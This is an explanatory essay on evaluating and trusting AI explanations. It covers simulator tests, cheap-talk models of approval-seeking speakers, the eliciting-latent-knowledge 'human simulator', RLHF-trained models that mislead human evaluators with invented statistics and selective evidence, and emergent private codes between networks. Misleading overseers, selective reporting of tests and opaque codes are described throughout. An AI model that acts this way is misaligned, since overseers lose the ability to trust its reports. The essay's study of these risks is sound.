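Danish Pruthi and colleagues evaluated explanations by how well they teach a student model. The student sees another model's explanations while learning to imitate that model, then has to predict its answers to new inputs without explanations. In this setup, an explanation can't help just by stating the answer to a training example, because the student already has that answer. Patrick Fernandes and colleagues later used the student's success to train the explainer.

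*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem returns when a large language model plays the student. In the tests, the student reads examples of a classifier's decisions with explanations, then predicts the classifier's decisions on new texts. The classifier got half of these texts wrong, so a student that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. On several datasets, students scored above 0.7 after seeing only the task description and the names of the classes, which means they made many of the same mistakes as the classifier without having learned anything about it.

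Explanations then made little difference. Three of the four simulators did slightly better with them, and the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, did worse. To explain a classifier that sorts biographies by profession, one method associated dentists with words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", while another offered "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor" as evidence against being a dentist. Both methods scored 0.712 on that group of professions. Explanations helped most clearly with emotion labels that are easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulator couldn't simply solve the task itself. Poché and colleagues note that these results don't prove the simulators ignored the explanations.

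An earlier remedy hid the class names behind labels such as "Class_1", so that the simulator would have to rely on the explanations. Poché and colleagues tested it with a deliberately empty explanation that only names the predicted class, for example by associating "Class_0" with "surgeon". This explanation beat every real concept-based method, because the simulator most needed to know which class each label stood for. They recommend including this kind of explanation as a baseline, using several simulators, and testing on more of the classifier's errors.

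### Training models to be predictable from their explanations

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) rewards a chain of thought for letting a simulator predict the model's answer to a changed question. In one setting, the prompt contains a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors a certain answer, and the changed question omits the hint. If the simulator guesses wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning, typically to say outright that the hint influenced it. The model makes up to ten attempts, stopping when the simulator guesses right, and training then favors the successful version over the original.

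In the other setting, a model writes related questions on the same topic. Hase and Potts kept only those on which the simulator and the model under study disagreed about the correct answer. This removes much of the benefit of the shortcut that Poché and colleagues found, because a simulator that gives its own answer as its prediction will tend to be wrong.

Training improved the detection of hints by 35 points, on a score that also penalizes false alarms, but improved predictions about the related questions by only 2 points. The smaller gain is probably the better guide for an overseer who doesn't know in advance what to look for. Disclosing a hint is much the same task every time, but the reasoning helps with related questions only if it shows how the model approaches the topic. The improvement also did not carry over to hints against an answer rather than for one.

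In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained a model's general descriptions of its own behavior. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to state in two or three sentences how it handles a category of request, and separately recorded its responses to such requests. A jury of copies of the same model, prompted to judge from several conflicting ethical standpoints, scored whether each response complied with the stated rule. When they trained only the explanations, the rules changed to fit the behavior.

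The main test used a different listener, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which predicted whether the model would refuse each of 400 borderline requests. The normalized gain from the rules was −0.09 before training, slightly worse than having no rules, and 0.81 after. Gemini also wrote new requests that the rules implied the model should refuse. The model refused 36% of them before training and 92% after. These effects are large for a listener that was not used in the training, though they concern a single yes-or-no decision.

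Without safeguards, however, the model tended to settle on "be safe" as its rule for everything. That rule may be accurate by the model's own idea of safety, which a jury made up of the same model can be expected to share, but an outsider can't tell from it which requests the model will refuse. Pres and colleagues countered this by asking what the model will write, what it won't, and under what conditions, and by choosing jurors who would disagree about a vague rule. The training requests also had to include some that the model refused. Qwen3-8B complied with nearly every request, so a precise rule could not score better than a vague one.

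A model can also become more predictable because its behavior changed. For example, a model that says it refuses every request, and does, is perfectly predictable. When Pres and colleagues trained the responses to match the rules instead, the attack success rate on a standard safety test fell from 15% to 0.5%, but the normalized gain was −0.29.

Unusual behavior on open-ended prompts seems to be harder to explain than refusals. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations of such behavior on five simulators, ranging from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. Before the explaining models were trained, the simulators did no better with the explanations than with the transcript alone. After training, the explanations helped the weak simulators but made the strong ones less accurate. The trained models learned to make confident, specific claims about what would change their behavior,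 and those claims were often wrong. The strong simulators presumably had more accuracy to lose by believing them, since they could already predict more from the transcript.

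## What if the speaker wants approval rather than understanding?

RSA assumes a cooperative speaker, but an AI system may not be one. Companies commonly train language models on human ratings of their answers, and raters can reward only what looks right to them. This training favors explanations that win approval, whether or not they inform the reader. Saying that the speaker "wants" approval is shorthand for that pressure, and the system need not intend to deceive anyone.

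### Two objectives and one listener

Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, put informing and persuading into the same notation. A speaker who aims to inform gives a message *u* the score

log L₀(*w* | *u*),

where *w* is the true state, as in basic RSA. A speaker who aims to persuade gives it the score

log L₀(*g* | *u*),

where *g* is whatever state the speaker would like the listener to believe in. If a rater approves of answers she believes are correct, then seeking her approval amounts to persuading her with *g* fixed at "the answer is correct".

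Suppose a coding agent has written a program that contains a bug. It can truthfully tell the reviewer either "it passes the three tests I ran" or "I haven't tested it on large inputs". The first sentence leaves her 80% sure that the program works, and the second leaves her 40% sure. With α = 1, the informing speaker weighs each sentence by how likely she would think a bug is after hearing it, 0.2 against 0.6, so it admits the gap in testing 75% of the time. The persuading speaker weighs each by her confidence that the program works, 0.8 against 0.4, so it admits the gap 33% of the time.

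If both speakers had a cruder picture of the reviewer, in which either sentence would leave her 60% sure, each would pick at random and admit the gap half the time. Learning how she really reacts therefore makes the informing speaker more candid and the persuading speaker less so. Feng and Tan suggest that developers record how users respond to different explanations, which would help an explainer with either aim.

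When the program works, the true state and the goal state are the same, so the two speakers behave identically. An evaluation that includes only cases where the system is right can't distinguish them.

### Helpful falsehoods

A speaker can also say something false to help the listener. *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2021) simulates a game in which colors and shapes are worth points. The listener chooses one of three objects, and the speaker may make one claim about what a feature is worth. If circles are worth 1 point and the best object is a circle, falsely claiming that circles are worth 2 makes the listener more likely to choose that circle.

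A speaker scored on the listener's beliefs always told the truth, and the listener picked the best object 50% of the time. A speaker scored on whether the listener picked the best object told the truth 33% of the time, and the listener succeeded 77% of the time. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of falsehood, because the truthful speaker chose among true claims at random and often mentioned a feature that was irrelevant to the choice. The exaggerations roughly doubled the listener's expected points in the situation at hand, from 0.54 to 1.18, but lowered them from 0.54 to 0.49 across all the situations the listener might face. In a further simulation, a speaker became more truthful when it took more of the listener's possible choices into account.

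People seem to balance truth against usefulness when they speak. *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts* (2024) gives the example that people asked the time often round to the nearest five minutes, but give the exact minute to someone setting a watch. *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) found in experiments that when the two goals conflicted, human speakers traded one off against the other by degrees and gave neither absolute priority. An overseer usually wants what she learns from an explanation to help with later decisions as well as the current one, so rewarding an explainer for one decision at a time may teach it to exaggerate.

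### Cheap talk

So far the listener has taken messages at face value. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), an economics paper, analyzes what happens when she knows that the speaker's interests differ from hers. In its model, the speaker observes a number and sends a message about it, and the listener then chooses an action that affects them both. The messages are *cheap talk*, which means that the listener can't verify them and sending one has no direct effect on the speaker's payoff.

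Let *t* be the true quality of a piece of AI work, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. An overseer reads the system's account of its work and gives it a rating *a*. Her loss is (*a* − *t*)², so she wants the rating to match the quality. The system's loss is (*a* − *t* − 0.1)², which is lowest when the rating is 0.1 too high. This difference of 0.1 is the speaker's *bias*.

Exact reports cannot last. If the overseer believed them, a system with work of quality 0.5 would report 0.6. Once she learned to subtract 0.1, it would report 0.7, and so on. But a coarser report can survive. Suppose the system says "weak" when the quality is below some cutoff *c* and "good" when it is above. The overseer does best by answering with the middle of each range, which is *c*/2 for "weak" and (1 + *c*)/2 for "good". When the quality is exactly *c*, the system must be indifferent between the two words,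 so the rating it wants has to lie halfway between the two ratings on offer:

*c* + 0.1 = (1 + 2*c*)/4, which gives *c* = 0.3.

The ratings are then 0.15 for "weak" and 0.65 for "good", which covers every quality from 0.3 to 1. A system whose work has quality 0.2 would like a rating of 0.3, but it can only get 0.15 or 0.65. Since 0.15 is closer to 0.3, it admits that the work is weak.

With a bias of *b*, the cutoff is 1/2 − 2*b*. It reaches zero at a bias of 0.25, and from there on the messages convey nothing. In the lecture slides *Cheap Talk*, Dean (2017) derives a general condition for this case that allows a third message only when the bias is below 1/12, or about 0.083. At a bias of 0.1, the parties can therefore sustain at most two messages. They may also do worse, because there is always an equilibrium in which the speaker's messages carry no information and the listener ignores them.

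The overseer's average loss with two messages is 0.031, compared with 0.083 if she hears nothing and zero if she learns the exact quality. The system's average loss is 0.041, but it would be 0.010 if the overseer could count on exact reports. The system would therefore choose to commit to honesty before learning how good its work was. Sobel's (2007) lecture notes on the same model, *Cheap Talk*, state that in general, for a fixed number of messages, both parties do worse on average as the bias grows.

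A speaker that only wants approval is a more extreme case, since it wants the same thing whatever the truth is. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare note that in equilibrium such a speaker must be indifferent among all the messages it ever sends. If one message won more approval, the speaker would always send that one. When approval rises with the listener's belief that the work is correct, every message the speaker sends must leave her with the same belief, so she learns nothing.

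These results describe parties who have fully adjusted to each other. *Cheap Talk with Multiple Strategically Interacting Audiences* reports that people in laboratory versions of the game tell the truth more often than the theory predicts. Training on ratings departs from the theory in a more worrying direction. Developers usually train a *reward model* to imitate people's ratings, then train the language model to score well with it. A fixed reward model doesn't start to discount exaggerated claims as the language model learns to make them, so exaggerating continues to raise the language model's score.

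### True statements that mislead

Forbidding false statements is at most a partial remedy, because an AI system could still mislead by choosing which truths to tell. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk, in which the speaker can lie freely, with games of disclosure, in which the speaker can withhold information but not lie. A rule against falsehood would at best move the system from cheap talk to disclosure.

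Barnett and colleagues studied such choices with a game called the Stick Contest. A judge has to decide whether the average length of five hidden sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, is above or below 5 inches. One contestant gains if the judge says "longer" and the other if the judge says "shorter". Each may reveal one stick. If the sticks measure 1, 2, 3, 4 and 9 inches, the average is 3.8, but the contestant for "longer" can show the 9, which is a real stick but gives the judge a misleading impression of the average.

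Selection also affects what weak evidence means. Suppose the contestant for "longer" shows a 6-inch stick. If that stick were a random pick, it would slightly favor "longer". But if it is the longest of the five, the other four would have to average more than 4.75 inches, with none over 6, for "longer" to be right, which is unlikely. A judge who expects the contestant to show the best stick should therefore lean towards "shorter".

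Many people reasoned this way. Of 723 participants, 67% expected contestants to show their strongest stick. When these participants saw weak evidence, their average judgment was 34.7 on a scale where 50 is neutral, so the evidence backfired. The other participants averaged 50.1. A rival model, in which people hold evidence to a minimum standard without thinking about the speaker, fitted the judgments almost as well overall, but it doesn't explain why the two groups differed. In the reference games of Sikos and colleagues, by contrast, listeners showed few signs of reasoning about the speaker. One likely reason for the contrast is that the Stick Contest told participants what each contestant wanted and had them think through the contestants' choices before judging.

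This effect doesn't require a motive. *The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence* (2022) shows that weak evidence for a claim can lower a perfectly rational observer's belief in it when the only distortion is selective reporting. If a developer generates many explanations and keeps the ones that raters prefer, those explanations are a selected sample even though none was written to persuade.

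True statements can also mislead through what they imply. A coding agent that has run two of forty available tests may report that all the tests it ran passed. A literal reader learns only that some tests passed, but a reader who expects a cooperative speaker will also infer, wrongly, that the agent ran enough tests to make the report worth giving. Fact-checking each sentence would not catch this, because the report itself is true. *Relevance in Cooperation and Conflict* distinguishes relevance to the speaker's goals from relevance to the hearer's. The 38 skipped tests matter a great deal to the hearer, but mentioning them would not help a speaker who wants approval.

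### Reporting what people would believe

In all of these games the speaker knows that it is choosing what the listener will think. But a model could behave the same way just by learning to reproduce its training labels. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe an imaginary security system, the SmartVault, that guards a diamond. Its *predictor* forecasts what the camera will show after each possible plan of action. A plan might let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the picture still looks fine. To forecast that picture correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering.

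The developers therefore train a *reporter*, which has access to the predictor's internal computation, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on simple cases in which people can tell what happened, and hope that it will also answer honestly in cases that people can't follow. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that could result:

- The **direct translator** takes what the predictor has worked out about the vault and puts it into human terms. If the predictor represents the diamond as being in a thief's bag, the reporter says that it is gone.
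- The **human simulator** works out what a person would conclude from the video and the plan, and gives that as its answer. If the tampered picture would fool a person, the reporter says that the diamond is safe.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers and earn the same reward on every training case that people judged correctly. Where people made mistakes, the human simulator does better. If raters mislabel 5% of the cases in a consistent way, for example, the human simulator can match all of those labels, while the direct translator disagrees with them. Because the human simulator models the listener so well, it is useless to an overseer who needs to learn something she doesn't already believe.

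*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) turns this argument into theorems. It calls an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it gives what the model considers most probable. The theorems concern "robustly capable" agents, which act optimally for their objective however the environment changes. If evaluators make mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent simulates the evaluators and is dishonest. If evaluators make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an agent that simulates them, as long as training doesn't favor some robustly capable agents over others.

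One example is a model trained on an engineer's verdicts to label code as correct or incorrect. Even if every verdict is right, the model may have learned either to spot bugs or to predict the engineer, and the difference shows only on code with bugs the engineer would miss.

Real models are not optimal in every environment, and the word "may" in the result gives a developer no estimate of how likely the bad outcome is. The result also applies only to training that depends on behavior alone, so methods that examine a model's internal state or make simulation harder to learn might still work. These methods have their own problems. For example, one proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more. As a counterexample, the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a reporter whose answers vary without being more honest, because it uses the predictor's internal state as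 a random number to pick one of the stories that a person would find consistent with the video.

### People judging models trained on approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward-model procedure described above, produces models that mislead people. They trained two small language models, each with about seven billion parameters. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs.

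For the questions, they compared a reward model based on judgments of similar arguments with one based on general chat preferences. For the programs, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded passing the two simplest tests for each problem. A pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge answers from before and after training, without saying which was which. The readers had three minutes per question, and the programmers had ten and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more money for correct verdicts.

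| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Verdicts that were wrong, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general chat preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness hardly changed in any of the three cases. When the reward was based on judgments of arguments, readers choosing between two options did worse than chance. Lack of effort does not explain this, since the readers used their full three minutes both times and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

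The trained model misled evaluators with methods much like those in the games above. It quoted passages that supported a wrong answer, invented convincing statistics, and no longer contradicted itself partway through an argument. Its programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58% of the full set but usually failed the evaluator's first test.

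Models that were instead rewarded for actual correctness misled people much less and gave better answers, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the damage. The experiment used small models, strict time limits and evaluators who judged only whether answers were correct, so its percentages are weak evidence about current systems or expert reviewers. It does show that the effect can arise even when nobody designs the reward to produce it.

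Training also led to inaccurate claims in Teneggi and colleagues' 2025 X-ray experiment and in the 2026 experiments in *Would this change your answer?*, although both studies rewarded a model listener's accuracy rather than its approval.

This behavior may also be difficult to detect from a model's activations. Wen and colleagues tried a *probe*, a small classifier that reads those activations. It detected bad code almost perfectly when the code came from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to sabotage programs, but it did little better than chance on the models trained with RLHF.

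### What a suspicious listener needs to know

A natural reply is that a listener who understands the speaker's motives can discount what it says. Barnett and colleagues model this by giving the speaker a mixture of the two objectives:

log L₀(*w* | *u*) + β × log L₀(*g* | *u*)

Here β is the strength of the wish to persuade. The suspicious listener then applies Bayes' rule with this speaker in mind.

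In the coding agent example, suppose the reviewer initially thinks the program has a 50% chance of working. The sentence about passing tests should raise her confidence to 73% if she knows that β is 0, to 67% if β is 1, and to only 54% if β is 4. As β grows further, she should come to ignore the sentence altogether. Discounting the sentence in this way protects her from being fooled on average, but it can't recover what the speaker left out.

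A suspicious reviewer also penalizes an agent for being candid. When the agent admits that it hasn't tested large inputs, a reviewer who assumes β is 0 should give the program a 31% chance of working. One who assumes β is 4 should give it 16%, because she thinks an agent that keen to persuade would admit a gap mainly when the program is bad. If the agent is honest and the program works, the suspicious reviewer is further from the truth. An agent trained on her ratings would learn to stop admitting gaps.

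To discount a speaker's claims correctly, the listener has to know which way the speaker leans and how strongly, and have some idea of what else it could have said. The judges in the Stick Contest knew each contestant's aim, the number of sticks and the range of possible lengths, whereas an overseer rarely knows how many tests an agent ran or how many drafts of an explanation a developer discarded. A more sophisticated speaker may also anticipate the listener's suspicion. Barnett and colleagues point out that speakers whose agenda is uncertain may avoid their strongest arguments to seem neutral, in which case a modest claim is no longer a sign of honesty.

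An overseer could try to estimate β from the system's record. But a system trained on approval has the most reason to be accurate where raters could check its claims, and those cases are also the easiest to put in the record. A good record on them may be weak evidence about the claims she can't check. She would learn more from cases that ordinary raters would get wrong but where someone with more time or information has established the truth, because the direct translator and the human simulator give different answers only in those cases.

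## Do models that learn to communicate from nothing invent private codes?

Lewis's game allows private codes, but it doesn't show whether players who learn by trial and error will settle on one. Since about 2016, researchers in *emergent communication* have had neural networks play such games from a random start, with no human language to build on. The networks that succeed usually settle on codes that people find hard to interpret. This happens for fairly specific reasons, though, and researchers have found ways to counter several of them.

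### A game between two untrained networks

Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, set up a referential game that later experiments copied. It uses photographs of 463 kinds of object, such as cats, apples and cars. One round goes like this:

1. The program draws photographs of two different kinds of object and marks one as the target.
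2. An existing image-recognition network turns each photograph into a list of numbers. The speaker receives both lists with the target first, and the listener receives them in random order.
3. The speaker gives every symbol in its vocabulary (10 or 100 symbols) a probability, and draws one symbol according to those probabilities.
4. The listener compares the symbol with each photograph and picks one.
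5. Both players get a reward of 1 if the listener picked the target and 0 if it didn't.

Both networks start with random weights, so at first the symbols mean nothing and the listener is right half the time. Networks normally learn by *backpropagation*, which traces an error back through each calculation to find how a small change in each weight would have reduced it. This requires quantities that change smoothly, but symbols are discrete, with nothing between symbol 7 and symbol 8. Many experiments therefore train the speaker with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning rule that makes the speaker's last choice more likely if the reward was better than usual and less likely if it was worse.

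Suppose a speaker has two symbols, A and B, and sends each half the time when it sees a cat. It sends A, and the listener, also guessing, picks the cat. With a usual reward of 0.5 and a step size of 1, the rule raises the probability of A for cats from 50% to 62%. The listener's own update makes it more likely to pick a cat when it next sees A. If the listener had picked the other photograph, the probability of A for cats would have fallen to 38%. Over thousands of rounds, such accidents become a convention, and a different random start might have produced a different one.

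Some experiments avoid the problem by letting the speaker send a list of numbers, so that the listener's error can propagate directly back to the speaker. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, point out that this in effect joins the speaker and listener into one large network, with the message as an internal layer.

After training, Lazaridou and colleagues' pairs picked the target in 99% to 100% of new rounds. One speaker design needed only two symbols for all 463 kinds of object, and these seemed to stand roughly for living and non-living things. Another design, with a built-in tendency to compare the photographs feature by feature, used up to 58 symbols. To test whether the symbols matched natural categories, such as mammals or weapons, Lazaridou and colleagues grouped the objects by the symbol the speaker used most often for them,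 then calculated what share of the objects belonged to the most common category in their group. The best result was 46%, 27 points above chance, which they took as tentative evidence that the symbols captured general properties of the objects.

### A code that also works on noise

Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, trained 100 pairs of players on the same game. For every two photographs, they measured how similar the speaker's internal representations were, how similar the listener's were, and how similar the original image data were. They checked how well these three sets of similarities agreed.

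In the 96 successful runs, the speaker's similarities correlated with the listener's at 0.98, but each player's correlated with the original data at only 0.33. In the four failed runs, the players agreed less with each other (0.39) and stayed closer to the data. Learning to communicate apparently moved both players away from the ordinary resemblances between things. In one run, the similarity between two photographs of avocados fell from 0.82 in the original data to −0.27 in the speaker's representation, while the similarity between a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94.

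Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the image data with random noise. Players trained on photographs still found the target 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In a harder version of the game, the speaker and listener see different photographs of the same two kinds of object, so they can't rely on the details of a particular picture. Players trained on this version scored 87% on noise, slightly better than their 83% on new photographs. When the researchers switched the target to the other noise pattern in a pair, the speaker's preferred symbol changed for more than 99% of the pairs. A symbol therefore seems to have meant something like "the one with more of this" rather than "dog".

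Success on noise proves only that the code can work without concepts. The players might still have used concepts when the input contained some, but this is unlikely, because photographs of the same kind of object became less alike in the players' internal representations than in the original data. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) argues that the result is not so surprising, since the players could compute a short code from low-level visual details, perhaps even single pixels. These findings make the tentative evidence for general meanings look much weaker. Anyone who labels such symbols by looking at examples may well find a plausible meaning that fits most of them, but will get no warning when it stops applying.

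### Structure under tight limits

A one-symbol message can't have grammar. Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, gave their players a short conversation instead. Each of the 64 objects has one of four colors, one of four styles and one of four shapes. The answerer sees an object. The questioner doesn't, but is told which two attributes to report. They exchange two rounds of questions and answers, one symbol at a time, and the questioner then names the two values. Both players receive a reward of 1 if both values are correct and −10 otherwise.

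A sensible code would have one word for each attribute and one for each value, so that the players could describe combinations they had never seen. Kottur and colleagues tested for this by keeping a fifth of the objects out of training.

| Symbols for questions | Symbols for answers | Can the answerer remember the first round? | Both values right on new objects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 25.6% |
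| 3 | 12 | Yes | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 74.4% |

All three versions scored 100% on the training objects. When each player had 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and gave every object its own code. A filled red triangle was "14, 31" or "40, 1". The second version had exactly as many symbols as there were attributes and values, but the players still didn't assign one to each. The meaning of the second answer depended on the first, and the answerer reused symbols for different values in different tasks. Stable words appeared only after the researchers limited the answerer to four symbols and erased its memory between rounds. The questioner then used "Y" to ask about shape and "X" to ask about color, and the answer "1" meant a triangle after "Y" and blue after "X".

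An outsider can't read "Y, 1, X, 1" either, so even this is a private code, but an outsider could learn it. A dictionary of three questions and twelve answers would cover every object, including ones its author had never seen discussed, whereas the first code needs a separate entry for each object. The test was small, with about 13 held-out objects and six possible tasks for each, but the differences between the three versions are large.

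### The longest messages for the commonest things

The most frequent words in human languages tend to be short. *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2019) tested whether networks would develop the same pattern. A speaker network describes one of 1,000 inputs in up to 30 symbols, and a listener network has to identify the input from the message. The most common input appears 13% of the time, a thousand times as often as the rarest.

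In pairs of networks that identified more than 99% of the inputs, the most common inputs got the longest messages, whereas people tend to use shorter words for common things. With an alphabet of 40 symbols, the average message was 29.4 symbols long, weighted by how often each input came up. The same average for the 1,000 most common English words is 3.7, and the shortest possible code would average 2.3.

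Chaabouni and colleagues traced this to the listener. Before training, speakers had no preference for long messages, and their output resembled random typing. But even untrained listeners responded more distinctly to the long messages that trained speakers had developed than to English words or the shortest possible code, so long messages were easier for listeners to tell apart. Training also didn't penalize speakers for length, which corresponds to setting *c*(*u*) to zero in the RSA equations. When the researchers added a penalty for every symbol, the average length fell to 7.2 and the most common inputs got the shortest messages. Fewer pairs then learned to communicate, and with a large enough penalty none did.

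The length of these messages therefore reflects what suited one type of listener network. A human listener, who tires of reading, would have pushed the code toward shorter messages.

### Ambiguous messages and misread messages

Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, derived the listener's contribution mathematically. In their main game, the speaker describes an object *x* in a message *m*, and the listener gives each object a probability ρ(*x* | *m*). The loss is the average of −log ρ(*x* | *m*), which is low when the listener gives the right object a high probability.

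For any speaker there is a best possible listener, which gives each object a probability ρ\*(*x* | *m*). It is the pragmatic listener of RSA, with the speaker's real behavior in place of an assumed model of it. The loss then splits into two parts:

average of −log ρ(*x* | *m*) = average of −log ρ\*(*x* | *m*) + average of log [ ρ\*(*x* | *m*) / ρ(*x* | *m*) ]

The first part is the **information loss**, which even the best listener would suffer because the messages are ambiguous. The second is the **co-adaptation loss**, which arises because the actual listener reads the messages less well than the best listener would.

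In the earlier example, the model shows a red light for both tests and real work. If the two are equally common and an overseer who sees red believes it is a test with probability 0.8, her average loss is 0.916. The best possible listener would give each a probability of 0.5 and lose 0.693, so the remaining 0.223 comes from her misreading. She can remove only the 0.223, by learning the model's habits. The model can reduce the 0.693 by using a separate light for real work, or the 0.223 by adjusting its use of red to what she already believes.

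Rita and colleagues followed both losses during training. Their objects had six attributes with ten possible values each, and the two networks trained on 4,000 of the million possible objects. The information loss soon fell to almost zero on both training objects and new ones. The messages therefore contained everything a listener needed, provided it was well enough adapted to the speaker. The co-adaptation loss kept falling on the training objects but rose on new ones, because the two networks had fitted their code to the examples they shared.

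The researchers then replaced the listener with a fresh network after every update to the speaker, and trained it only until it stopped improving on a separate set of objects. To judge the resulting codes fairly, they trained another new listener on each finished speaker's messages and tested it on new objects.

| Listener during training | Attributes the new listener got right | Structure of the code |
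| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained continuously, as is usual | 58% | 0.22 |
| Trained continuously, with the best standard remedy for overfitting | 87% | 0.30 |
| Replaced each time and stopped early | 95% | 0.39 |

The last column is the correlation between how similar two objects are and how similar their messages are. Restraining the listener also helped in a game with photographs of faces. It raised the score from 39% to 69% when the players trained on 1% of the photographs, but only from 94% to 97% when they trained on the full set.

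When Rita and colleagues removed co-adaptation from the speaker's loss, the score on new objects was 15 points lower, so co-adaptation isn't harmful in itself. A speaker seems to benefit from training with a listener that is still learning, and to do worse when the listener has memorized its quirks. Applying the standard remedies to the speaker instead of the listener didn't bring similar improvements.

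In the from-scratch experiments, these scores come closest to measuring whether an outsider can follow a code. But the outsider was a network of the same type as the original listener and had 4,000 labeled examples to learn from, and an overseer seeing a code for the first time has neither advantage.

### When signals only look like communication

Researchers can also see communication where there is none. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) trained two networks to play a game. Both networks see a table of payoffs, send each other a symbol and then act at the same time. The payoffs change every round, so knowing what the other player is about to do should help.

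The players seemed to announce their intentions, even when their symbols never reached the other player. In the smallest version of the game, a common measure of how much a player's symbol reveals about its own next action was 0.202, well above the level for random symbols. The researchers then repeated the training but replaced every symbol with a random one before it reached the other player. The measure was still 0.198, though the players couldn't have been using their symbols to coordinate.

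The cause was that each player used the same internal layers to choose its action and its symbol. Those layers learned to sort situations by the right action, so the symbols were sorted the same way, even when the researchers did not train the part that produced them. With separate networks for actions and symbols, the measure dropped to 0.028.

Lowe and colleagues recommend changing the message while holding everything else fixed, and measuring how much the listener's behavior changes. In the normal version of their game, the listener's behavior barely changed in 89% of rounds with the smallest payoff table and in 99.9% with the largest. Correlating messages with the listener's actions can miss a listener who relies on every message. If one player always announces its move truthfully, the best reply to the same announcement may be left in one round and right in the next, depending on the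 payoffs. Averaged over many rounds, the announcement and the reply then appear unrelated.

An overseer could still use such by-products to predict what a system will do. But she would be wrong to think that two systems use them to coordinate, and cutting the channel would achieve nothing. The real signal may also be somewhere she isn't looking. For example, Lazaridou and Baroni mention agents that passed information through the number of turns they took, regardless of what the messages contained.

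### Translating a learned code

Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, accept that networks will have their own code and try to translate it. Nobody has a set of texts in both the code and a human language to learn from, so they propose that two messages mean the same thing if both would lead a listener to the same beliefs about the speaker's situation.

Their method estimates how likely each situation is given a network's message, based on how the network has used that message. It does the same for every English phrase in records of people playing the same game, then translates the message as the phrase whose probabilities are closest, on average, to the message's. It uses the same measure of distance as Rita and colleagues' co-adaptation loss.

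The other obvious approach, choosing the phrase that makes the listener act correctly, can produce false statements. In an example from Andreas and colleagues, a network has a word for "hexagon", but the people in the game only say "few sides" or "many sides", and the listener must pull a lever for "large" or "small". If the hexagon and the few-sided shape are large but another many-sided shape is small, "few sides" gets the listener to pull the right lever, although it is false. The researchers want users to form true beliefs about the system, so their method chooses "many sides". They also prove that the listener loses little expected reward as a result. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the average distance between the beliefs is at most *D*, the loss is at most √(2*D*). A distance of 0.02 therefore means a loss of at most 0.2.

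The hardest test was a driving game in which two cars that can't see each other have to avoid a collision. A listener got one message and had to say which of two situations the speaker had been in, so guessing would score 50%. Networks scored 85% on messages in their own code, and a simulated human listener scored 77% on real people's messages. The same simulated listener scored 57% on translations of the networks' messages. Translation from English into the networks' code did slightly better, at 61%. A cruder method, which picks the phrase people use most often in the same situations, scored 45% in both directions.

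Matching beliefs was the better method in the driving game and in two simpler games about colors and birds. But its result of 57% means that most of the information in the networks' messages about driving was lost. The method chooses from a fixed list of phrases, and the human drivers may never have said anything equivalent to the networks' messages. It also requires researchers to know the situation behind each message. An overseer translating a model's account of its own hidden state usually lacks that knowledge, which is why she needs an explanation.

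### How much of this applies to language models?

Galke and Raviv (2024), in *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks*, review three early mismatches between emergent codes and human language, and report that researchers have fully or partly resolved all of them. Short messages for common things appear when the speaker is "lazy" and the listener is "impatient", meaning that it tries to guess before the message ends. Codes become more systematic when researchers periodically reset the networks, so that they have to learn the code again. A later reanalysis also suggests that the original measure of how systematic the codes were had missed some of their structure. The third mismatch concerns the size of the group that shares a code. Neural networks therefore don't inevitably produce opaque codes, but they do so when nothing in the training discourages it.

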